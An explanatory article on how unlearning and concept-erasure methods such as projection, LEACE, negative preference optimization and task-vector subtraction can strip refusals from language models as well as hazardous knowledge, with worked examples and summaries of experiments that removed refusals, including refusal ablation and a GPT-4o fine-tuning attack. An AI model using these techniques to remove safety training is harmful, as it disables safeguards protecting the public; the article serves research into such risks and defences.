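# Using knowledge-removal methods to strip safety training from AI models

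## Refusals, hazardous knowledge and the methods that remove them

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write from enormous quantities of text. Developers usually train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Researchers call this behaviour *refusal*. *Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. A developer might use it to remove facts from a model that would help someone produce a biological weapon, so that the model would be of little use to an attacker even if it did not refuse.

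Unlearning can remove a model's refusals as well as hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports applying unlearning to refusals on a single topic in two models, from the Mistral and Qwen families. Refusals fell on that topic and on unrelated ones. It is therefore an open question whether improving unlearning makes the world safer. The answer depends on where a model's knowledge and refusals come from, who can edit the model, and how completely each kind of removal works.

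### Where knowledge and refusals come from

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of small calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, and these numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters. When the model processes a sentence, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers and passes them on. An *activation* is the list of numbers the model computes at one point in this calculation. The model uses the same weights for every request, but its activations change with every word.

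*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training, the process that sets a model's weights, into two main stages. In the main training run, or pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The resulting base model has learned a broad range of information, including virology if the training text contained virology papers.

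Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Much of it is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Safety training* is the part that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or have it produce replies and reward the ones human raters prefer.

Post-training adds capabilities as well as refusals, so it is a simplification to say that models learn knowledge first and refusals later. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to post-training, especially in mathematics and programming. The simplification is more accurate for stored facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models acquired most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and others in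 which that knowledge proved hard to remove afterwards.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied how post-training changes models internally. They gave a model a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, and recorded its activations. They then gave it a false one, placing Seattle in France, and replaced a single activation with its counterpart from the true statement. If the swap moved the model's output from "false" towards "true", that location carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated this at every location to map where the knowledge was. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

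Du and colleagues also compared the models' *refusal directions*. A refusal direction is the direction in activation space along which requests a model refuses differ most clearly, on average, from those it answers. The base model's direction did not match the post-trained model's, and it had limited effect when transferred to that model. Post-training had left the facts where they were but built much of the refusal mechanism anew. The models were small and the facts were harmless ones about cities, numbers and Spanish words, so applying the result to hazardous biology in a much larger model is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

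Jain and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such results in 2023. They argued that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact underneath, and that a little more training can bring those abilities back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with the passage that makes this argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the same argument about safety training in particular.

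If the account is right, a model's replies are a poor guide to the knowledge inside it. *DANGERLENS* (2026) examines this by comparing two copies of a model. One copy received ordinary safety training, while the other was exposed to harmful examples before receiving the same training. Attacks from a standard test of harmful requests succeeded at similarly low rates against both copies, so the researchers measured how accessible the hazardous concepts were inside each one.

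### Who can edit a model

Most of these edits require access to the weights. The developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text in and receive text back. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, where the customer supplies examples and the developer runs the training. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight* model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private.

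| Kind of model | Who can train it further | Who can edit its activations or weights directly |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight, text access only | The developer | The developer |
| Closed-weight, with a fine-tuning service | The developer, and customers within the limits of the service | The developer |
| Open-weight | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The developer of a closed-weight model can also filter out dangerous requests or answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Casper and colleagues point out that a person running an open-weight model can switch such filters off. That leaves only the protection in the weights themselves, which consists of the model's refusals and any gaps in its knowledge.

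A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It cannot recall the copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could edit them as freely as someone who downloaded an open one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

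There are still good reasons to release weights. Outside researchers can study the model, small organisations can adapt it to a minority language or a medical speciality, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Several of these benefits depend on being able to edit the weights, which also lets people remove the refusals.

### How removal works, and what people built it for

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the field back to efforts to remove the influence of particular training examples from classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. European data-protection law lets people ask a company to erase their data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. Retraining the model without the record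 would remove it, but for a leading language model that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers look for a cheaper edit with nearly the same result. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists privacy, copyright, efficiency and ethics as motives.

The most common approach is more training. A developer assembles a *forget set* of examples whose influence should be removed and a *retain set* of examples whose influence should stay. Barez, Fu and colleagues describe several ways to use these sets in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025). Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text. On its own this tends to damage unrelated abilities, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on the retain set. Representation misdirection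 trains the model to produce activations resembling random noise when it processes hazardous text, so the later layers receive little usable information.

A gentler variant replaces the unwanted material with something else. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich experimented on the *Harry Potter* novels, a natural test case for copyright. They built a dictionary that matched names in the books to generic substitutes and used it to make replacement training text. Other researchers have paired questions on the unwanted subject with a fixed reply such as "I don't know". Barez and colleagues count training on fixed replies as unlearning, but it is hard to distinguish from safety training on a narrow subject, because the model learns to withhold an answer and may well keep the knowledge behind it.

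*Concept erasure* changes a model's activations so that a linear classifier detects a chosen concept in them no better than chance. A linear classifier is about the simplest test of whether activations contain a piece of information. It multiplies each activation by a fixed factor, adds up the results and outputs yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. If such a classifier can distinguish biographies of men from biographies of women by their activations, a program that ranks job candidates can use the difference too. Much of the early work targeted this kind of bias, but the method applies equally to other concepts. *Refusal ablation*, which hobbyists call abliteration, is a closely related method that deletes the refusal direction from a model's activations or weights.

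Developers can also subtract a learned change from a model's weights. To make a model produce less abusive language, for example, a developer can train a copy of it on abusive text, then calculate how much each weight in the copy differs from the original. These differences, called a task vector, represent the effect of the extra training. Subtracting them from the original weights moves the weights in the opposite direction. According to Barez and colleagues, experiments with this method have reduced abusive output and removed chosen material without harming other abilities, though the results are sensitive to the settings.

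Dangerous knowledge became a target later, and it is harder to remove. A person's address is an identifiable item in the training data, but the ability to plan work with a pathogen draws on facts scattered across many harmless documents. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may reconstruct this ability from what remains after unlearning. The overlap between harmless and dangerous knowledge also means that unlearning can remove too much. Vaccine makers and attackers both use virology, and *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* describes how standard methods damage harmless expertise close to the forbidden subject. Such damage is an *off-target effect*, a change in behaviour that an edit was not meant to cause.

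None of these procedures depends on the content being dangerous. Barez and colleagues define the aim of unlearning as making a system forget specific "knowledge or behaviors" shown in a set of examples. Someone who has downloaded the model can use refusals as the examples, where a developer might use passages about pathogens.

### Knowledge and refusal as separate targets

A model may refuse a request even when it has the knowledge to fulfil it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat limiting a model's capabilities as a separate goal from making it follow human intentions and values. They also distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, which leaves it in the model and recoverable. In their account, training on demonstrations and preferences mostly suppresses capabilities. Unlearning is meant to remove them, but the paper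 cites several studies in which the supposedly unlearned knowledge came back.

A model that refuses to answer can look the same from the outside as one that lacks the knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which included a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The version meant for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer.

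The same researchers made a version without refusals through *harmful fine-tuning*, which is further training that weakens or removes a model's refusals. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals of such requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI did not release this version. A further version, which also received specialist biology training and practice with a web browser, scored above human experts on the questions where the release version had scored zero. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater skill, so the gap overstates how much the refusals had been holding back.

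O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest example of a model without the knowledge, though they kept the knowledge out rather than removing it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents that touched on hazardous biology. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the pre-training documents. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. An unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but no worse on unrelated abilities. They had not had the usual chat assistant training, so a habit of refusing is unlikely to explain their low scores.

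An attacker would gain little by stripping the refusals from such a model, because it has little hazardous knowledge to reveal. The attacker would have to add that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models resisted further training even after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Supplying the information in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, was much easier, and the filtered models could use it. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

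## Why the same edit can remove knowledge or refusals

A developer removing hazardous knowledge and an attacker removing refusals can run the same calculation on different examples. The worked examples here all concern the language of a text, because a harmless target shows how the calculation works as well as a dangerous one.

### Erasing a concept from activations

Suppose a model reads many sentences in French and many in English, and a researcher records one activation for each sentence. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The French activations average (2, 5) and the English ones average (2, 1). Subtracting the English average from the French average gives (0, 4). Dividing that by its length, 4, gives the unit vector r = (0, 1), an arrow of length one that points from English towards French.

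The simplest form of concept erasure deletes the part of each activation that lies along this arrow. It replaces every activation h with

h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r multiplies the matching numbers in h and r and adds the results. It measures how far h extends in the direction of r. For h = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1), the dot product is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0, 1) from (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). This operation, called a projection, also moves both group averages to the same point, (2, 0).

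Researchers compute real language directions in much the same way. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes averaging a model's activations over 1,000 sentences in one language and subtracting the average for the other languages. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues used a single projection along a difference of averages to remove gender from word representations.

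Making the averages equal defeats linear classifiers because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. A group's average score is therefore the score of its average activation. Once French and English share an average activation, every linear classifier gives them the same average score.

Iterative nullspace projection, an older method introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), reaches a similar result by trial and error. Researchers train a linear classifier to detect the concept, project out the direction it relies on, and train a new classifier on what is left. They repeat this until a new classifier does no better than guessing. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information. After 35 rounds aimed at gender in word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100%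 to 49.3%.

Each round also deletes a direction that may have carried other information. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) reports an early use of the method on language identity in a multilingual model. *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023) applied it to the same target, but the researchers had to stop before all the language information was gone because further rounds would have ruined the model's ability to fill in missing words.

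Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the trial and error with a proof and a formula in *LEACE*. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing, in a sense made precise below, if and only if every group has the same average activation. The single projection above is therefore enough for two languages, but eleven languages can require removing up to ten directions. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), uses the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that makes the averages equal while changing the activations least.

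A small example shows what information LEACE, the smallest edit, preserves. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the topic, either 1 or −1, and the second is the topic plus the language, with French as 1 and English as −1. A French text on topic 1 then has the activation (1, 2). Projection sets the second number to zero, giving (1, 0), which removes the topic information in that number along with the language. LEACE uses the first number to estimate the topic's share of the second and keeps that share, giving (1, 1). If all four combinations of topic and language are equally common, the average squared change is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE.

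Belrose and colleagues erased grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from one layer of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the categories partly detectable. They also erased the categories at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method based on ordinary projection. Deleting random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model was evidently using the grammatical information.

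### What LEACE guarantees

After the edit, no linear predictor using the activation can achieve a lower average penalty than one that always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex penalty, including those normally used to train classifiers.

This guarantee is slightly weaker than "no better than chance" suggests. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help tell two groups apart when their averages are equal. Suppose three French texts score −1, −1 and 2, and three English texts score 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, yet a cut at zero sorts four of the six texts correctly. Ordinary training would not find this cut, because the two large mistakes cancel out the four small successes.

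The guarantee also applies to a dataset as a whole, not to each part of it. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, an edit erases gender from a set of biographies overall, but a classifier could still recover it among the nurses. Similarly, French and English texts might have equal averages overall but different averages among recipes.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to data unlike the data used to fit the edit. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (*Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, 2026) fitted LEACE to twelve languages in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Afterwards, sentences in those twelve languages were mixed together in the activation space, but sentences in six other languages still clustered somewhat by language. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) estimated language directions from one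 set of translated mathematics problems and projected them out of activations from another set. New linear classifiers trained on the edited activations still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. They used projection rather than LEACE, but the change of dataset probably explains part of this result, because averages that coincide on one set of problems may differ on another.

### Training a model to stop producing a text

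Gradient ascent, the reversal of ordinary training, has no natural stopping point. It keeps making the unwanted text less likely even after the model has effectively stopped producing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon destroys the model's other abilities and leaves it writing gibberish. They proposed a different loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

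loss = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop answering in French, and the forget set contains questions together with the French answers the model used to give. The terms then have these meanings:

- p is the probability that the model in training assigns to one of those French answers, given the question.
- p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same answer. The ratio p/p₀ starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds.
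- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It controls how quickly training eases off. As β approaches zero, the method turns into gradient ascent.
- ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the 1 inside it, the loss can never fall below zero.
- 2/β is a scaling factor. It makes the first push on the weights as strong as gradient ascent's.
- The average runs over all the examples in the forget set.

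With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. When the French answers have become 100 times less likely, the ratio is 0.01. Raised to the power 0.1, that is about 0.63, so the loss is 20 × ln 1.63, or about 9.8.

| Probability of the French answers, compared with the start | Loss | Strength of the push, compared with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.9 | 100% |
| 100 times lower | 9.8 | 77% |
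| 10,000 times lower | 6.7 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 times lower | 4.5 | 40% |

The falling numbers in the last column keep the model usable. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting values in proportion to the number of training steps, while their method moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. They also got better results by adding ordinary training on a retain set, which in this example might contain answers in English and Spanish.

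Zhang and colleagues derived the loss from direct preference optimization, a common way of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, by deleting the part that refers to the preferred reply. The user therefore does not have to specify what the model should write instead, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes.

### Subtracting a change from the weights

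*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task vectors, the differences that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. To make a model worse at French, a developer trains a copy to be better at it, then subtracts the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.58 in the copy, its entry in the task vector is 0.08, and subtracting that gives 0.42. Developers usually multiply the vector by a factor, λ, before subtracting it, to set the strength of the edit. With λ = 0.5, the weight becomes 0.46.

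The method assumes that if a step in one direction improves an ability, a step in the opposite direction will damage it and little else. No theorem guarantees this, but experiments often support it. Ilharco and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 Large on abusive comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no visible effect. Gradient ascent eliminated the toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion.

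Stronger subtraction eventually damages other abilities along with the target. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tested task vectors transferred between different image-recognition models. At half strength, subtraction lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At full strength, the drops were 35.2 points on the target and 4.5 and 6.7 points on the controls. At higher strengths, accuracy on the target and the controls fell together.

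### The target enters only as data

In each of these methods, the user specifies what to remove by supplying examples of it. The rest of the procedure is the same whatever the examples contain.

| Method | Examples that would make French the target | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Activations labelled French or English | Find the difference between the averages and delete that direction |
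| Iterative nullspace projection | The same | Train a classifier, delete its direction, and repeat |
| LEACE | The same | Find the smallest edit that makes the averages equal |
| Negative preference optimization | Questions with French answers | Lower the probability of the answers relative to the original model |
| Task-vector subtraction | French text for fine-tuning | Fine-tune a copy, then subtract the change |

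Nothing in the right-hand column is specific to French. A projection takes labelled lists of numbers, and the formula gives a result for any labelling that gives the groups different averages. Replacing "French" and "English" with other labels changes r but not the calculation. The developers of these methods presented them as general tools from the start. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested removing tense, parts of speech or topic as well as gender. Ilharco and colleagues define a task as a dataset and a loss function, and they subtracted vectors for recognising traffic signs and handwritten digits in the same way as the vector for toxic text. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses against social bias, untruthfulness and hallucination.

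Refusals fit this description just as languages do. A model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers form two groups, each with its own average. Refusals are also texts, and training can lower their probability. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal ablation as the projection above, with r calculated from harmful and harmless requests.

Researchers have already moved methods between targets in both directions. Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization to remove memorised data, and *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* reports using the same loss with a model's own refusals as the forget set. Conversely, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes its version of the projection from 2024 work that included a study of refusals, and uses it to examine how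 models process different languages.

Nobody can therefore make one of these algorithms work on dangerous facts but fail on refusals by changing its general formula. A programmer could add a separate check on the examples, but anyone running the code on their own computer could remove it. Improvements such as LEACE's smaller edit and the greater stability of negative preference optimization also apply to any target the user can describe with examples.

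### Why refusals and knowledge may respond differently

The same procedure will run on either knowledge or refusals, but it may not work equally well on both, because its effectiveness depends on how the model stores each one.

Projection suits a target that depends on a single direction. If one signal in the activations determines whether a model refuses, deleting that signal should stop the refusals and leave most other abilities intact. Brugere and colleagues describe refusal in current models as depending, to a first approximation, on one such direction. A body of knowledge, by contrast, consists of answers to thousands of separate questions, and many of those answers also have harmless uses. Erasing the direction that distinguishes virology texts from other texts would remove that distinction, but not necessarily any facts about virology.

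Even a seemingly simple property like the language of a text is partly spread across many directions in a model's activations. Punglia and colleagues measured how these activations change when the same problem appears in another language. At the layer they examined most closely in the Qwen2.5 model, ten directions accounted for 47.9% of the change and a hundred for 74.0%.

Some languages are also easier to remove than others from the same model. In *LangFIR* (2026), researchers deleted two directions for each language in Llama 3.1 8B. For most languages, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language and hardly changed on the others, but deleting the directions for English had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that English may be mixed with general concepts inside the model. If they are right, hazardous biology may be more like English than like the other languages,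 because a model learns it together with a great deal of ordinary biology.

Hazardous knowledge also has to be removed more thoroughly than refusals. Negative preference optimization lowers the probability of particular replies, and a model can achieve this by suppressing them without losing the underlying ability. For example, a model that has stopped answering in French may still understand French. Suppression is inadequate for hazardous knowledge, which may remain recoverable, but it is enough for an attacker removing refusals, who only needs to change what the model writes. A developer who releases an unlearned model also has to expect people to try to restore the knowledge, whereas nobody is trying to restore the refusals in an attacker's copy.

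This doesn't make refusals inherently easy to delete. If a single signal controls them, that is a result of how developers currently train models, and different training might spread that control more widely through the model. Some individual facts might also be stored in a compact, removable form.

LEACE's guarantee is also limited, because it covers only detection by linear classifiers. A language model is not linear, and its later layers can combine the numbers in an activation in ways that no linear classifier can. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender to 49.3%, a small neural network still detected it with 85.0% accuracy. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit could hide a concept from every nonlinear method without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated.

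Either detection or behaviour can also change without the other. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) describes applying LEACE to models that match pictures with captions. The accuracy of linear detection of the caption's language fell from about 99.8% to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing. The models' success at finding the right caption changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, about as much as when random directions were removed.

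The opposite happened in language models. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, found that projecting out language directions made models increasingly answer in English, regardless of the question's language. Punglia and colleagues made a related edit to Qwen2.5, weakening the language directions in the middle layers and strengthening them near the output. The share of answers in the question's language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. Yet when they completely deleted the same kind of directions at any one layer, a new linear classifier could still identify the language almost perfectly. An edit can therefore change what a model does while leaving the concept easy to detect.

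Brugere and colleagues claim that applying INLP (iterative nullspace projection) or LEACE to refusal would remove the refusal behaviour itself. That may well be true of current models, but it does not follow from the methods' guarantee, which concerns only separability. Their own defence trains a model to keep refusing while making harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction, so it relies on refusal not depending entirely on that separability.

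Researchers have to edit real models to learn how many signals control refusals in a particular model and how much other ability is lost when refusals are removed. They also need experiments to tell whether knowledge that has become improbable in a model's answers has left the weights or is merely harder to reach. After each edit, they need to test both what the model writes and what further training can recover.

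## Experiments that train refusals away

In 2025, two research groups took unlearning methods designed to remove data or knowledge and used a model's own refusals as the forget set. Song, Kim and colleagues presented *Refusal Is Not an Option* at the USENIX Security conference in August, and Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues released *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* in November. In both experiments, the models usually lost a large share of the targeted refusals and kept most of their general abilities.

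Researchers had been documenting since 2023 that harmful fine-tuning can remove refusals. The new results therefore matter mainly if unlearning lets an attacker do something that fine-tuning does not.

### Refusals as the forget set

Song and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, were worried about companies that let users ask them to delete material from a model. A malicious user could submit refusals instead of personal data, and if the company processed the request, it would weaken the model for all its customers. The scenario is partly hypothetical, because companies disclose little about how they handle such requests. The experiment also shows what someone could do to a downloaded model on their own computer.

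The researchers tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They collected about 500 refusals from each model and tried four ways of making it forget them: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, task-vector subtraction, and direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer some other text to the refusal.

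They then gave each model two sets of harmful instructions and ran the replies through Llama Guard, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The harmfulness score is the percentage of replies it marked unsafe.

| Unlearning method | Llama, 300 instructions | Llama, 4,948 instructions | Phi, 300 instructions | Phi, 4,948 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
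| Direct preference optimization | 61.3 | 56.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 67.0 | 52.6 | 75.7 | 72.7 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 32.0 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 5.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.7 | 45.1 | 35.0 (mostly broken text) | 25.0 (mostly broken text) |

Song and colleagues summarise these results as an average 11-fold rise for Llama and a 61.8-fold rise for Phi. The Phi figure is misleading because it averages a rise of about 11-fold on the smaller set with one of 113-fold on the larger set, where the original model gave unsafe replies to only about 20 of the 4,948 instructions. If Phi had started at Llama's rate of 2.8% on that set, the same final scores would have given an average rise of about 13-fold.

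The percentages are a better guide than the multiples. Averaged over the four methods, both models afterward gave unsafe replies to between 42% and 53% of the instructions, depending on the set. Phi was therefore not much more vulnerable than Llama, although its multiple is more than five times as large.

Song and colleagues measured the probability each model still assigned to its old refusals. In Llama, gradient ascent cut that probability to 2.8% of its original value and negative preference optimization cut it to 8.0%, yet negative preference optimization produced more unsafe replies. Making a refusal improbable is evidently not enough to get an answer, because the model still has to write something else that makes sense. After gradient ascent, Phi mostly failed to do so.

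General ability hardly changed. Across five tests, including general knowledge, reasoning and fluency, Llama's average score fell from 55.3 to 53.9 at worst, and Phi's from 59.4 to 57.0. A forget set about a tenth as large still raised the harmfulness scores roughly fivefold on average.

Repeating the edit was more likely to damage the model's abilities. After seven rounds of task-vector subtraction with small forget sets, Llama's average score on the ability tests had fallen to 18.5, leaving the model close to useless.

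Song and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its harmfulness score on the 300 instructions rose 2.21-fold, from 7.7 to 17.0. This is about 28 more unsafe replies, a far smaller increase than in the open models. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to OpenAI's checks on replies while the model is in use, and partly to customers' limited control over training. They reported the weakness to OpenAI.

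They also built a detector for companies that accept unlearning requests. It is a small language model trained to recognise refusals in the submitted text, and it caught an average of 92.7% of the malicious examples across five test sets, ranging from 84.7% to 100%. This measure, called recall, does not count honest requests that the detector would reject by mistake. There may be few of these, since someone who wants their address removed has little reason to submit a refusal.

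The detector's misses could still matter, given that small forget sets worked. And it only helps a company that controls the training.

### Unlearning and fine-tuning compared

Mushtaq and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, wanted to switch off a model's refusals on one topic without changing its refusals on other topics. They had a legitimate use in mind. A chatbot for doctors has to answer medical questions that a general assistant might decline, and retraining a model for every such customer is expensive.

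The researchers used Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters each. They chose two topics, cybersecurity and a broader category they call safety, which they drew from general tests of harmful requests. For each topic, they collected the model's refusals and applied negative preference optimization to them. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the models on answers that other freely available models had given to the same requests.

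This is the most useful experiment for judging what unlearning adds, because the same researchers applied both methods to the same models and topics. The table gives the percentage of requests refused and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model and target topic | Measure | Original | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | Refusals on the topic | 67.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
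| | General knowledge | 59.7 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | Refusals on the topic | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| | General knowledge | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Mistral, safety | Refusals on the topic | 94.0 | 36.6 | 25.8 |
| | General knowledge | 59.1 | 58.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen, safety | Refusals on the topic | 98.0 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| | General knowledge | 71.7 | 71.5 | 65.5 |

The two methods were about equally effective on cybersecurity. Unlearning's numbers are slightly lower, but the researchers had set aside only 100 cybersecurity requests for testing, so the gaps of 1.5 and 3 percentage points represent only a few replies.

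On the broader topic, fine-tuning removed more refusals from both models than unlearning did. It also lowered Qwen's general knowledge score by 6.2 points, compared with 0.2 for unlearning. Fine-tuning itself may not have caused all of that loss, because the example answers for this topic came from a small model and Qwen may have learned some of that model's weaknesses.

In an early attempt at unlearning on the safety topic, Qwen stopped giving its usual refusals and began to refuse in the form of computer code. The researchers had to retrain more of the model before it complied. Negative preference optimization does not specify a replacement for the refusals, so a model can satisfy it by refusing differently. Fine-tuning on example answers makes this less likely, because the examples show the model what to write.

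### The loss of refusals on other topics

Both unlearning and fine-tuning also reduced refusals on topics they weren't aimed at. After Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned Mistral's refusals on safety, its refusals of requests involving bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%, and those on cybersecurity fell from 67% to 10%. Fine-tuning had similar effects, and in Qwen it lowered refusals on bias more than unlearning did, from 100% to 34.5%, compared with 62% after unlearning.

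Unlearning refusals on cybersecurity, the narrower edit, had less effect on other topics. It lowered Mistral's refusal rate on safety from 94% to 64%, but changed its refusal rates on the remaining topics by less than seven percentage points.

To look for an explanation, the researchers calculated a direction for each topic that summarised the models' activations on requests on that topic, then measured how closely activations on other topics lined up with it. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was closest to the activations on safety requests. The safety direction overlapped broadly with all the other topics. These overlaps match the pattern of lost refusals, but two edits are too few for the match to be more than suggestive. A simpler possibility is that all the topics share one refusal mechanism, which any sufficiently strong edit will damage.

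Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to undo the spread by adding a retain set. It contained ordinary harmless exchanges and refusals on the other topics, which the model was supposed to keep. The table shows Mistral's refusals, in percent, when safety was the target.

| Topic | Original | Unlearning | Unlearning with retain set | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
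| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 45.0 | 96.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 17.0 | 99.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 30.2 | 53.1 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 43.0 |

With unlearning, the retain set only partly restored refusals. Refusals on cybersecurity came back completely, but those on bias recovered only 17 of the 57 points they had lost. The retain set worked much better with fine-tuning in Mistral, which then refused more than before on some topics. On these figures, fine-tuning with a retain set looks like the better choice for a developer who wants a medical chatbot that still refuses to write malware.

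By contrast, an attacker who wants a model with no refusals at all benefits when the loss of refusals spreads, and has no reason to use a retain set.

Some of the spread would help ordinary users. Unlearning refusals on safety also cut the share of harmless test requests that the models refused, from 42% to 34.5% for Mistral and from 51.5% to 10.5% for Qwen.

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread *emergent misalignment*, a term from earlier work in which fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. They measured a drop in refusals, which is milder than volunteering malicious advice to someone who asked an innocent question.

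### Harmful fine-tuning since 2023

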